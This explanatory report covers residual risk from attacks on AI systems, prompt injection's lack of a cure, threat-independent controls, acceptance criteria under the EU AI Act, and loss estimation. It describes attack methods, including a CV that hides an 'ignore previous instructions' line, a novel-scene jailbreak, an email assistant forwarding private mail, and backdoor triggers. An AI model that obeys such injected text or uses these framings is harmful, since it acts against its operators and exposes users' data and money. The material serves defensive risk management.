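# Residual risk from attacks on AI systems: judging what is acceptable and adding threat-independent measures

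## What residual risk is, and why attacks on AI systems leave some

Residual risk is the risk that remains once an organisation's controls are in place. The term comes from general risk management, where people rarely expect to eliminate a danger and have to decide whether they can accept what remains. For artificial intelligence, the question arises mainly with adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make an AI system misbehave, leak information or fail, through its inputs, its training data or the tools connected to it. Developers have defences against most known attacks, but few of these stop every variant, so an organisation that runs an AI system holds some of the risk itself, whether or not anyone has documented it.

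### The main attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the kind of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. People often notice nothing odd about the altered input. In one case, a vision system mistook altered stop signs for speed limit signs.

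Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples, which damages the finished model. Researchers demonstrated this on spam filters as early as 2008. In the backdoor variant, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later triggers a wrong answer by putting the same pattern into an input.

Privacy attacks extract information about the training data. In membership inference, for instance, an attacker uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, which is a serious leak if the set was a hospital's list of patients with one disease. Model extraction targets the model itself. A competitor might query a paid prediction service through its ordinary interface and use the answers to learn how the model behind it works.

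A jailbreak is a prompt that lets a user get around the restrictions a developer has put on a model. For example, a user whose request for malicious code is refused may then ask for a scene in a novel where the hero types out the program line by line.

Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. In the indirect form, the attacker doesn't interact with the system but writes something it will later read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the centre's technical director for platforms research, David C, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that instructs the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The person harmed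 is often the system's user. Vassilev and colleagues note that an email assistant could follow instructions in an incoming message and forward the user's private messages to an attacker.

### Inherent, residual and overall residual risk

NIST uses "risk" to mean a combination of how much an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. Inherent risk is the risk before accounting for any controls, and residual risk is what remains with the controls in place.

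Invented figures for the recruiter's tool can illustrate the difference between inherent and residual risk. If 50 of the 10,000 CVs it reads each year carry hidden instructions, and 40 of those would work against an unprotected model, the inherent risk is 40 wrongly approved candidates a year. A filter that stops nine in ten of them leaves a residual risk of four. But that figure holds only while candidates keep using wordings the filter catches. If somebody posts a better wording on a forum, the four may become thirty, even though the filter hasn't changed. Residual risk from an attack is less stable than that from, say, a worn bearing, because it depends on what other people learn to do.

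Overall residual risk is all the remaining risks of a system judged together. The same tool might also leak applicants' data, or drift because someone has tampered with its training data. A manager could reasonably accept each of these risks alone but reject them together. A draft standard in the catalogue of DIN, the German standards body, has separate clauses on acceptance criteria for residual risks and for the overall residual risk. A provider may not market a system whose overall residual risk is unacceptable, according to a summary of Article 9 of the EU's AI Act by VDE, the German electrotechnical association.

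### Why prompt injection has no cure like the one for SQL injection

SQL injection is nearly thirty years old, and security staff know it well. It affects websites that paste whatever a visitor types into a form straight into an SQL database query. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, the database runs it, and the visitor can read or alter everything the database holds. This happens because the machine treats the visitor's data as an instruction. Two other old families of vulnerability, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows, have the same cause.

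Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the database engine processes commands and values differently. The developer sends the two separately, and the engine never interprets a value as a command, whatever characters it contains, so nobody has to recognise malicious input.

Many experienced web security people misread prompt injection as the same mistake because the two look alike, and David C set out to correct this misunderstanding. The recruiter's developer joins an instruction (score this CV against our requirements) to a stranger's document and sends both to the model as a single prompt. Sending them separately would not help, because a language model takes a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The instruction and the CV are both earlier tokens in that sequence. Nothing inside the model corresponds to the engine's distinction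 between command and value, so a parameterised prompt would have no such distinction to enforce.

Developers can partly protect a system by running detectors for injection attempts, training a model to give its operator's instructions priority over anything in the data, or marking where the untrusted text begins and ends. David C regards all of these as ways of imposing a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. They are still useful because they make an attack less likely to work. He is most critical of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways, and he advises readers to be wary of any product whose vendor claims it stops prompt injection.

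He then proposes treating the problem as a kind of confused deputy, in which an attacker with few privileges tricks a component with many into using them on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", and the designer has to plan for that. If the model can call tools, an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to them. The main protection should therefore be ordinary, deterministic code that restricts what the system can do. He recommends a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges drop to that party's. A model that reads email from strangers would then get only the tools its owner would give a stranger. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for the system, a language model may be the wrong choice.

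This argument reasons from how current models work and presents no measurements, and its author says only that it is "very possible" that complete mitigation never comes. An architecture with a real internal boundary between instructions and data would remove the argument's main premise, and the post does not prove that such an architecture is impossible. That possibility is little help to someone deciding about a system that goes live next month. Designers can also draw a boundary around the model instead of inside it, as Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH proposed in 2025. David C cites their work with approval, and it fits his case because the protection no longer depends on the model's own ability to resist attacks.

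His worry comes partly from the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on SQL and before most of them had dealt with the flaw. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now putting generative AI into most kinds of software at a similar stage of understanding.

### The limits of defences in general

Prompt injection is the clearest case, but defences across the whole field lack guarantees. Modern cryptography often uses algorithms proven secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack technique can defeat them.

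Several theoretical results suggest that defences will leave some risk. Tramèr showed that detecting adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion attacks, is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so detection is no easier. Another result shows that if a language model has any probability of an undesired behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it, so training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it leaves the model open to attack. Further work found that no model-based detector can prevent every impermissible output. Goldwasser and colleagues described hidden functions that a supplier could plant in a model without anyone being able to detect them, though in 2025 it was still an open question whether such an attack is practical.

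Defence is still worthwhile despite these results, because an attacker has to find a prompt that works. Vassilev and colleagues defend adversarial testing before release for much the same reason. Testing can close many routes and make a successful attack require more effort or skill than potential attackers have. But they doubt that testing is enough by itself. Organisations that trust a model with high-stakes work may need other measures as well, and designers who expose a model to untrusted text may do best to assume that injection will sometimes succeed.

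It is also hard to tell how good a defence is. Researchers test under different assumptions and with different methods, so their results are often hard to compare. A new defence often looks very strong until someone tries an attack that its inventors didn't foresee. The inventors should try to break it themselves, but this is slow and difficult, which weakens many evaluations. The failure rates that researchers have since measured are part of estimating a particular system's risk.

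Organisations accept some residual risk by choice. A model optimised to withstand attacks may be less accurate on ordinary inputs and may treat groups of people less fairly. Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system has a given property, could provide some of the missing guarantees, but it is so expensive that it has so far been used mostly in fields where regulators require it. An organisation can reasonably choose a less robust system for these reasons, but it then needs some idea of how much risk it has accepted.

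Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much residual risk to accept, because tolerance depends so heavily on the application. In an interview for Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks*, Apostol Vassilev, who supervises a research team at NIST, said that attacks currently outmatch the available defences in number and power. He therefore advised organisations to harden the model and its platform with traditional cybersecurity measures, settle on a "risk budget" they can tolerate, and work out in advance how they would recover if an attacker got in. This is one author's remark to a journalist, and it includes no method for setting the budget. But he is right to ask for both a budget and a recovery plan, because setting the budget forces organisations to make a decision before an attack, and the plan is useful even when nobody saw the attack coming.

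### Specific countermeasures and threat-independent measures

A specific countermeasure, such as an injection filter, defends against a known attack or class of attack. A threat-independent measure, such as a recovery plan, gives protection that does not depend on knowing which attack occurred. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the measure would work unchanged if the cause were a software bug, an insider or an unknown attack.

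An injection filter is not threat-independent, because it looks for hostile text and would miss a bug that sends the same payment twice. A spending cap in a separate payment system is more or less threat-independent, because the system compares the amount with a limit, whatever the reason for the payment. Most measures fall somewhere in between.

| Measure | Software bug | Insider | Unknown attack |
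|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for injected instructions | No effect | No effect | Works if the new text resembles the old |
| Alerts on failed tool calls | Often works | Weak if the insider's access is valid | Works if the attacker has to experiment |
| Human approval of large transactions | Works if the approver sees the real transaction | Fails if the insider is the approver | Weaker if the attacker can influence what the approver reads |
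| Spending cap outside the AI system | Works | Fails if the insider can raise it | Works unless the attacker can reach the cap as well |
| Tested offline backup | Works for lost or corrupted data | Fails if the insider can destroy it | Works for lost or corrupted data |

Even the last two rows contain conditions. The insider column is the hardest to satisfy because almost any control has an administrator. An organisation that calls a measure independent should be able to say who can switch it off.

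The alerts are a middle case. David C recommends logging tool calls and responding to the failed ones, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Defenders don't need to know the attack's wording, but they depend on the attacker making mistakes along the way.

Many of the available detectors are themselves language models, so the NCSC argument applies to them as well as to the models they protect. Both read the same hostile text, and one well-made text might get past both. This would be a common-cause failure, where one fault or attack defeats several measures at once. Using two language models in a row may still be worthwhile, but they should not count as two independent barriers.

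A threat-independent measure limits particular kinds of harm, whatever their cause. The spending cap limits financial losses but does nothing about a leaked customer list, and a backup restores deleted records but does not undo a theft. An organisation therefore chooses these measures by listing the harms it fears rather than the possible attacks. The harms are usually easier to list, because the organisation knows what its system can reach, while other people decide how to attack it.

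Specific countermeasures are still worth keeping because they reduce how often attacks succeed. Even with a cap on the damage from each attack, the damage adds up if attackers reach the cap every week.

### Residual risk as a matter for auditors

The *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)*, published in 2021 by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), sets a baseline of security for auditors to check in cloud services that use machine learning. It extends C5, an older catalogue for cloud services in general. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, a page for users, explains how the two fit together. C5's criterion OIS-06 requires a provider to run a systematic risk management process. AIC4 presupposes that process, and its criterion SR-02 requires the provider to consider AI-specific attacks within it. The provider analyses the threats, including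 attacks that extract data from a model, and puts suitable safeguards in place. The audit report should inform customers what form of robustness the service has, how far the provider can ensure it, and what its limits are.

The customer then reads the report, decides whether the level of security is sufficient for the intended use, and bears the residual risk. BSI states that the existence of a report does not imply that the service's robustness is appropriate for a given application. Use of the catalogue is voluntary and does not lead to a certificate. BSI neither selects the auditors nor reviews their reports.

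The 2021 announcement promised a baseline that independent auditors could reliably assess, but according to the explanations, how far anyone can audit robustness is an open question. The two statements are compatible if the auditor mainly checks whether the provider analysed the attacks and installed safeguards, without determining how well the model would withstand an attack. A customer who takes an AIC4 report as evidence that attacks fail is reading too much into it. The catalogue also predates the term "prompt injection" by a year, and BSI has decided not to update it while international work on test criteria is still in progress.

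The later documents are broader in scope. BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) is meant to help banks and insurers across the EU apply the AI Act. It pairs its criteria with suggested methods and tools for technical tests and document reviews. The consultancy d-fine, in a document of the same title, counts almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including security and robustness. A bank that follows the technical part has to test its system as well as describe it, which is closer to what it needs to judge residual risk.

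The newest is the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, or A5, which BSI published as a draft open for comment until 31 August 2026. According to *A5* (2026), by the security consultancy usd, it addresses providers, operators and those who oversee AI systems, a much wider scope than the cloud services covered by AIC4. The audit method follows C5 and is based on ISAE 3000, an international auditing standard. The first criteria form a baseline module that applies to any AI system, whatever its technology or application. A provider might still meet some of these criteria with a defence against one particular attack, so they are not necessarily threat-independent.

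### The order of the work

An audit report can inform the decision to accept a risk, but the organisation that runs the system has to make it, and the order of the steps matters. The organisation first sets its acceptance criteria, the rules for how much residual risk of a given kind it may accept. It does this before it has any test results, so that the results can't influence the criteria. Next it estimates the risk that remains after its specific countermeasures. Where the estimate exceeds a criterion, it adds threat-independent measures, some to limit what a successful attack can do, and others to detect an attack of unknown kind, stop it and recover from it. It tests these measures by starting from a successful attack and measuring the harm they still allow. Then the risk owner, the named person with the authority to accept the risk and the duty to answer for it, accepts or refuses the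 remaining risk and records the reasons, along with the events that will reopen the decision. A new attack technique should be among those events, since it can make the estimate wrong even if the system hasn't changed.

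## Setting the acceptance criteria before testing

An organisation that tests its system first and chooses a threshold afterwards can nearly always find one that the system passes. Suppose the supplier of the recruiter's CV tool tests it on 1,000 CVs with hidden instructions, and it wrongly approves 38. If no limit was set beforehand, 5% will seem a natural choice. If the tool had approved 70, someone would have argued for 10%. This can happen without dishonesty, because by the time the results arrive, the company has usually announced a launch date and spent the budget, and everyone involved in the decision would like the system to pass.

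People can choose a measure to suit the results as easily as they can choose a threshold. In this test, 3.8% of attempts succeeded, but an attacker with ten independent tries would succeed at least once about 32% of the time, and a report could include either figure. A criterion therefore has to specify what the testers count, over what period, and, if the estimate is a range, which figure in that range to compare with the threshold.

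Article 9(8) of the EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The reason for setting a test threshold in advance is the same as for an acceptance criterion, but the threshold covers less, because the share of attacks that succeed doesn't account for how many people will attack or how much harm each success causes.

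The organisation sets early criteria when it knows least about its system, so a limit may turn out to be far too strict or too lax. It can then change the limit, but it should write down a reason that would have been just as good had the results been different, and test again under the new limit.

### Kinds of criterion

The simplest acceptance criterion is a fixed limit. The recruiter might accept at most five wrongly approved candidates a year. With its filter, the tool wrongly approves four and would pass, until a better wording of the attack raised that number to thirty. Anyone can check such a limit, and a manager under pressure can't easily reinterpret it. But people can seldom justify choosing five over four or seven, and once the tool meets the limit, nobody has a reason to improve it, even at almost no cost.

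"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a criterion from British safety law, keeps up the pressure to improve. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may stop only when the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a second reader for the CVs would cost the recruiter €2,400 a year and prevent three of the four wrong approvals, each of which wastes €400 of interviewers' time. ALARP would probably still require the recruiter to pay, because a cost of twice the €1,200 benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. The recruiter could refuse if the second reader cost €50,000 a year.

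The law sets no fixed ratio at which the cost of reducing a risk becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the organisation that would have to pay usually makes that judgement. ALARP also sets no upper limit on risk, so a very high risk could satisfy it because reducing that risk would be extremely expensive. Britain's Health and Safety Executive deals with this by adding fixed limits. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is generally intolerable and that a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, with ALARP applying in between.

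A rule to reduce risk "as far as possible" ignores cost. The recruiter would have to pay for a second reader, then a third, then a better filter, since each would reduce the risk further. The rule is attractive because nobody can use expense as an excuse when someone else's safety is at stake. Taken literally, though, it is satisfied only when the recruiter switches the tool off. This is a particular problem with attacks, because there is always another detector to add. EU law on medical devices also requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", but defines the phrase to mean as far as possible without adversely affecting the balance of benefit and risk.

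In a cost-benefit test, the organisation adopts a measure if the benefit exceeds the cost. The recruiter would not hire the second reader, because that would cost €2,400 and save €1,200. The method makes assumptions explicit and lets a manager compare very different measures. It also needs a price for every harm and a probability for every attack, and the probability depends on what attackers learn to do. The totals can also hide who loses. For example, an honest applicant may have lost an interview place to a cheat, and the €400 does not include that loss.

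An organisation can also compare a new system with the one it replaces. French railway engineers have long used a rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. If the recruiter's human screeners used to let through ten dishonest CVs a year, a tool that lets through four is an improvement. This comparison needs no prices, and the organisation may already have the records. However, the old system may have been poor, and an average can mislead when an attacker is involved. The screeners made ten separate mistakes, but a wording that gets past the model may work in every CV that contains it, so the tool could have a far worse year than the screeners ever had.

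Criteria that depend on competitors are more contentious. Anthropic, an AI developer, describes in its Responsible Scaling Policy how it will manage catastrophic risks from its models. In earlier versions, it pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. The revision that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could therefore treat two models with the same dangers and safeguards differently, depending on a competitor's progress.

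A serious argument for such a rule is that if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place, the public may be no safer, and the careful company loses whatever influence it had. But a close rival does not make a company's model any less dangerous to the people exposed to it. If every leading developer adopted the rule, each could point to the others and none would ever pause, however high the risk became. The size of a lead is also hard to measure, so a company could choose the estimate that supports the answer it wants. An ordinary business has less excuse, since its customers lose just as much money to an attacker if its competitors are equally careless.

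### What Article 9(5) requires

The AI Act doesn't specify which of these kinds to use. It sorts systems by risk, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that this sorting is an abstract assessment by the legislator and the European Commission, which leaves part of the concrete assessment to providers and deployers. Neither the Commission's original impact assessment nor its recent guidelines give a specific method for calculating risk.

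Article 9 governs risk management for high-risk systems. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimates and evaluates them, and adopts measures against them. Article 9(5) requires the measures to be such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It sets no numerical threshold and does not specify who makes the judgment. In practice the provider does, since it runs the process.

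The same paragraph also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", to put mitigation and controls in place where appropriate for risks it cannot eliminate, and to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. So a provider could sincerely consider a residual risk acceptable and still be in breach, if a feasible design change would have reduced the risk further. Reconciling the design duty with the requirement that residual risk be acceptable takes some view of how much effort the law requires.

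Article 9 covers attacks to some extent. Providers have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can be intentional according to a note in the draft European standard on AI risk management. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. Article 9(3) limits the scope to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information. Prompt injection falls within that scope even if nobody can eliminate it, because designers can do a good deal to mitigate it.

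### The dispute about reasonableness

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", taking into account the state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that this was unworkable, especially if read narrowly, and would achieve neither trustworthy AI nor a proportionate burden on business, the Act's two aims. A provider can almost always do more, so the wording gave honest providers no stopping point and regulators little basis for distinguishing a good effort from a poor one.

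They preferred the European Parliament's draft, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis and stated more openly that judging what is acceptable depends on values and context. They drew on negligence law and the regulation of medical devices to explain what reasonableness would involve. A reasonable provider in this sense considers how likely and how serious a harm is, what a precaution would cost, and what good the system does.

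A company could use the word "reasonable" to decide that safety is too expensive. Fraser and Bello y Villarino respond that the judgements need civic legitimacy. Regulators should give detailed guidance or take part, and the people affected should have a meaningful say. Without those conditions their proposal is considerably weaker, because the company that saves the money would also decide what is reasonable.

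The final Act compromised by changing "as far as possible" to "in as far as technically feasible". The new wording is not obviously more lenient, since many measures are technically feasible but prohibitively expensive. The word "reasonably" appears in Article 9(3), which limits the risks the article covers, but not in the acceptance clause. Teichmann nevertheless links acceptable residual risk under the Act to ALARP in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. In his account, precaution and proportionality together shape what providers must do before release, and their measures should reflect the state of the art.

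Reading Article 9(5) as an ALARP test is sensible, and parts of the text support it. Article 9(4) refers to "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures, and Article 9(2) calls for measures that are "appropriate and targeted". But ALARP depends on whether a measure's cost is disproportionate, and Article 9(5) doesn't mention cost. A strict regulator could hold that a provider who skipped a feasible design change because of the expense has broken the law. The duties do not yet apply, so the courts have had little occasion to settle this. A provider who relies on ALARP would do well to record which feasible measures it rejected and what each would have cost, because it would need that record under either reading.

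"State of the art" could serve as the point at which a provider stops adding defences. The draft standard defines it as what people currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research, so a provider would not have to install every newly published defence. But this benchmark is weak where general practice is poor, as it was for years with SQL injection.

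### The draft standard and its status

EU product law usually sets essential requirements and leaves standards bodies to work out how to meet them, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains. For AI risk management, the relevant draft standard is prEN 18228, mentioned earlier. Under its scope clause, in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), providers must "establish objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

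Clause 4.4 of the draft sets general requirements for the acceptance criteria and the processes for establishing them. Clause 4.2 makes management responsible for the policy behind the criteria, rather than the engineers who will run the tests. The clauses on criteria come well before those on risk analysis, testing and the evaluation of residual risk. One annex covers criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, and another covers the objective evidence for establishing criteria. The draft defines objective evidence as data that supports "the existence or verity of something" and can be obtained by observation, measurement, test or other means.

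An acceptance criterion can be "objective" in a useful but limited sense. A provider can write it so that two people who read the same results reach the same verdict, and can give evidence for the facts behind it. But evidence cannot determine the limit. Measurements can show how often an attack succeeds, and accident records can show what risks people run elsewhere, but neither shows how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many.

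The omission of levels is deliberate. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, EU standardisation typically avoids hard normative questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found earlier that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to answer the legal and political questions raised by the essential requirements. Most of the experts it consulted also saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society. The committee's restraint is partly justified, because technical experts have no mandate to decide how much risk to people's rights a society should tolerate. But it leaves that decision to the provider, who has even less of a mandate. The process remains controversial. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked for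 more openness in the development of these standards.

The draft has changed. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reported in February that the committee had finished a version in December and sent it to the Commission, with a revised scope awaiting approval. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* still carries a Slovene summary that appears to predate the revision. That summary lists methods for determining whether a set of measures will lead to an acceptable level of risk, and it includes impacts on organisations, but the May 2026 scope contains neither.

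The standard is still a draft. It reached the enquiry stage, at which national bodies comment, on 7 May 2026, almost fifteen months after the due date in the same catalogue entry. DIN set the German public enquiry for 11 September to 11 November 2026. iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. After publication, the Commission must still cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal before authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements (a presumption of conformity). The first AI Act standard cited this way was EN 18286, on quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). It gives a presumption for Article 17 but not for Article 9.

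The EU postponed the duties partly because the standards were delayed. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies against planning for another extension, because the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards. If the standard is published in March 2027 as planned, providers of Annex III systems will have about eight months before their duties start. They should not wait for it to set their criteria, since they already know it will contain no levels.

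### Who accepts a risk and who bears it

A company often already has a figure for the losses it can bear, but Article 9 does not allow it to use that figure as the acceptance criterion for everything, because the article concerns health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft standard is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations" and includes damage to property only where that damage can affect people's health, safety or rights. Recruitment is one of the areas in Annex III. The recruiter may be content to lose €1,600 a year on four wasted interviews, but that figure does not help in deciding whether the tool treats applicants acceptably.

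*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) discusses autonomous robots that keep learning after release, but its argument about residual risk applies just as well to attacks. It argues that a risk does not become acceptable just because the designers have used every available safeguard. The remaining risk must be limited and justified, and it must be possible to revise the judgement that it is acceptable.

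Calling a risk limited requires knowing more than its likelihood and severity. Van Lier and colleagues also ask how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether the effects are reversible, and whether small risks could add up. They would tolerate a fairly frequent failure if it stayed contained and was easy to repair, but not a catastrophe merely because it was unlikely. This counts against using expected loss as the only criterion, since it may be the same in both cases.

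Their condition of justification concerns who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress. They follow the philosopher Behnam Taebi in separating social acceptance from ethical acceptability. People may put up with a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative, so their acceptance does not show that the risk is fair. A company may also accept a small risk that falls entirely on its workers or vulnerable users. In the recruiter's case, the employer accepts the risk, while the honest applicant who loses an interview bears part of it and probably never finds out.

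This objection applies to every kind of criterion in use. A fixed limit, an ALARP judgement or a cost-benefit test can be sound and still leave the harm with people who had no say. Van Lier and colleagues don't propose a threshold, and their preprint doesn't solve the problem of how to consult people nobody can identify in advance, such as next year's applicants. An organisation can still act on the objection by writing a separate criterion for each group that could be harmed, asking representatives of that group what they would tolerate, and arranging redress before the system goes live. It should not treat its own gains as offsetting other people's losses.

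### The payment assistant's two criteria

An invented firm plans to introduce an assistant, built on a language model, that reads suppliers' email and handles the payment of their invoices. Anyone who can send the firm an email can put text in front of the model, so the firm has to expect attempts at prompt injection. Before testing anything, it sets two criteria for losses from attacks on the assistant:

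- The expected loss may be at most €20,000 a year.
- The chance of a single loss above €25,000 may be at most 5% in any year.

The expected loss is the average of all possible losses, weighted by probability. It shows whether the assistant is worth its running cost, but it can be low even when a rare loss would be disastrous. A 10% yearly chance of losing €150,000 meets the first criterion, because the expected loss is €15,000, but fails the second. Fifty frauds of €1,000 each would cost the firm €50,000 in a year without one large loss, so they would meet the second criterion and fail the first.

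The two criteria together still allow a loss that might bankrupt a small firm. A 4% annual chance of losing €400,000 meets both, since the expected loss is €16,000 a year and the second criterion limits only how often a large loss may happen, not its size. A hard limit on what the assistant can pay would close this gap, or the firm could add a third criterion for ruinous losses. When the directors agree to the 5% figure, they should also know that it means about a 40% chance of at least one large loss in ten years, if the annual chance stays the same and the years are independent.

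Both criteria are fixed limits, which suits a small firm because its accountant can check them. Unlike ALARP, they don't require the firm to adopt a cheap improvement once it is under the limits. That is acceptable here because the firm itself bears the losses if it is lax.

The example covers only the firm's own money, but an attacker might also use the assistant to obtain a sole trader's bank details or divert a payment that a small supplier needs for wages. Those people have not agreed to the €20,000 or the 5%, so the firm would need separate criteria for harm to them. It would need these even though Article 9 probably does not apply to the assistant, since paying suppliers is not among the Annex III areas that Legal 500 lists.

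## Estimating the risk that remains after specific countermeasures

Before an organisation can compare a system with its acceptance criteria, it needs an estimate of the harm that attacks will still cause once its filters and other specific countermeasures are running. The usual estimate multiplies three numbers:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds with the controls in place × average loss per success

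Suppose people try 1,000 times a year to talk a shop's chatbot into a discount it should refuse. If one attempt in 200 succeeds and each success costs the shop €300, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.005 × €300, or €1,500 a year. Attackers have some influence over all three inputs.

### The misuse equation

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a preprint on turning test results into deployment decisions, gives the same product for a single exposure, such as one incoming email:

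E[L | A] = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt, controls) × E[S | success]

E stands for an average, P for a probability, and the vertical bar for "given". L is the loss from misuse, and S is the severity of a successful attack. A is the configured system, meaning the model with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. If the organisation gives the model a new tool, A has changed, and the old test results may no longer apply. Multiplying the formula's result by the number of emails in a year gives the yearly estimate above.

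R-BED has a separate equation for technical failures, which multiplies the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm despite the controls, and the severity of that harm. A prompt injection fits either equation, since an attacker misuses the system and the model also fails. An organisation should enter it under only one equation to avoid counting the same loss twice. The failure equation helps when a control acts late, because it separates the chance that the model follows instructions in a hostile email from the chance that money then leaves the account.

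Srivastava also requires organisations to record residual risk as "an upper bound or an explicit abstention, never silently zero". If testers tried to break a system and failed, the organisation records the highest attack success rate still consistent with the test. If nobody tested, it records that it has no estimate. A claim about a rate counts as supported only when the organisation set the threshold before the test and the upper bound is at or below it. Otherwise the claim is unresolved, and an unresolved claim about a serious harm rules out ordinary deployment.

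R-BED is one independent researcher's proposal, and nobody has shown that organisations that use it make better decisions. Srivastava acknowledges that most of its parts are standard. Its rule about upper bounds and abstentions is still worth adopting, because people tend to read an empty box in a risk register as zero risk.

### Why each factor is hard to estimate

The number of attempts is usually the least reliable input. A company can count past attempts in its logs, but those attackers faced an older system and may have given up because nothing worked. Srivastava warns that the probability of an attempt changes with the system and its controls. Above all, attackers try more often once an attack works, because reusing successful wording takes almost no effort and whoever found it can sell it to others.

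This makes the multiplication wrong as well as the input. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of a quiet year, with 100 attempts, of which 0.5% succeed. It has a 10% chance of a bad year, in which a working attack circulates and 20% of 2,000 attempts succeed. The average number of attempts is 290 and the average success rate is 2.45%, which multiply to about seven successes a year. The true average is about 40, because the many attempts and the high success rate come in the same year. It is therefore better to estimate the successes in each kind of year and then average them, weighted by probability.

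An attacker's costs give some idea of how many attempts to expect. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models, looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5, the lowest of the four, and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The search found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, so FAR.AI rightly reported only a lower bound of $14,200 for each. The cost of finding a prompt injection may be quite different. Still, $278 would not deter a fraudster who hopes to collect €50,000, and even $14,200 might not.

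An attack's measured success rate depends on what the testers count as an attempt. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations in which the attacker could rephrase and persist. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives success rates for GPT-5.4 of 2.7% for single messages and 24.7% for conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and 16.2%. Amazon's Nova Micro had a lower rate for conversations (30.9%) than for single messages (64.9%), so no standard factor converts one rate into the other. An organisation that counts whole conversations in its logs should not multiply that count by a success rate per message.

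Companies often have records of past losses, but the average can understate severity because it reflects what earlier attackers chose to take. A fraudster who can name the amount will ask for the largest payment likely to go through, so a company whose past frauds averaged €5,000 could lose €50,000 in one payment. The value at stake may also exceed the loss, since a bank can sometimes recall a transfer. Srivastava recommends also recording a stressed loss, which is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, and listing its assumptions without assigning a probability. For a system that reads email, the scenario might be an attacker sending the same successful malicious message fifty times over a long weekend.

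### Why a defence must face adaptive attacks

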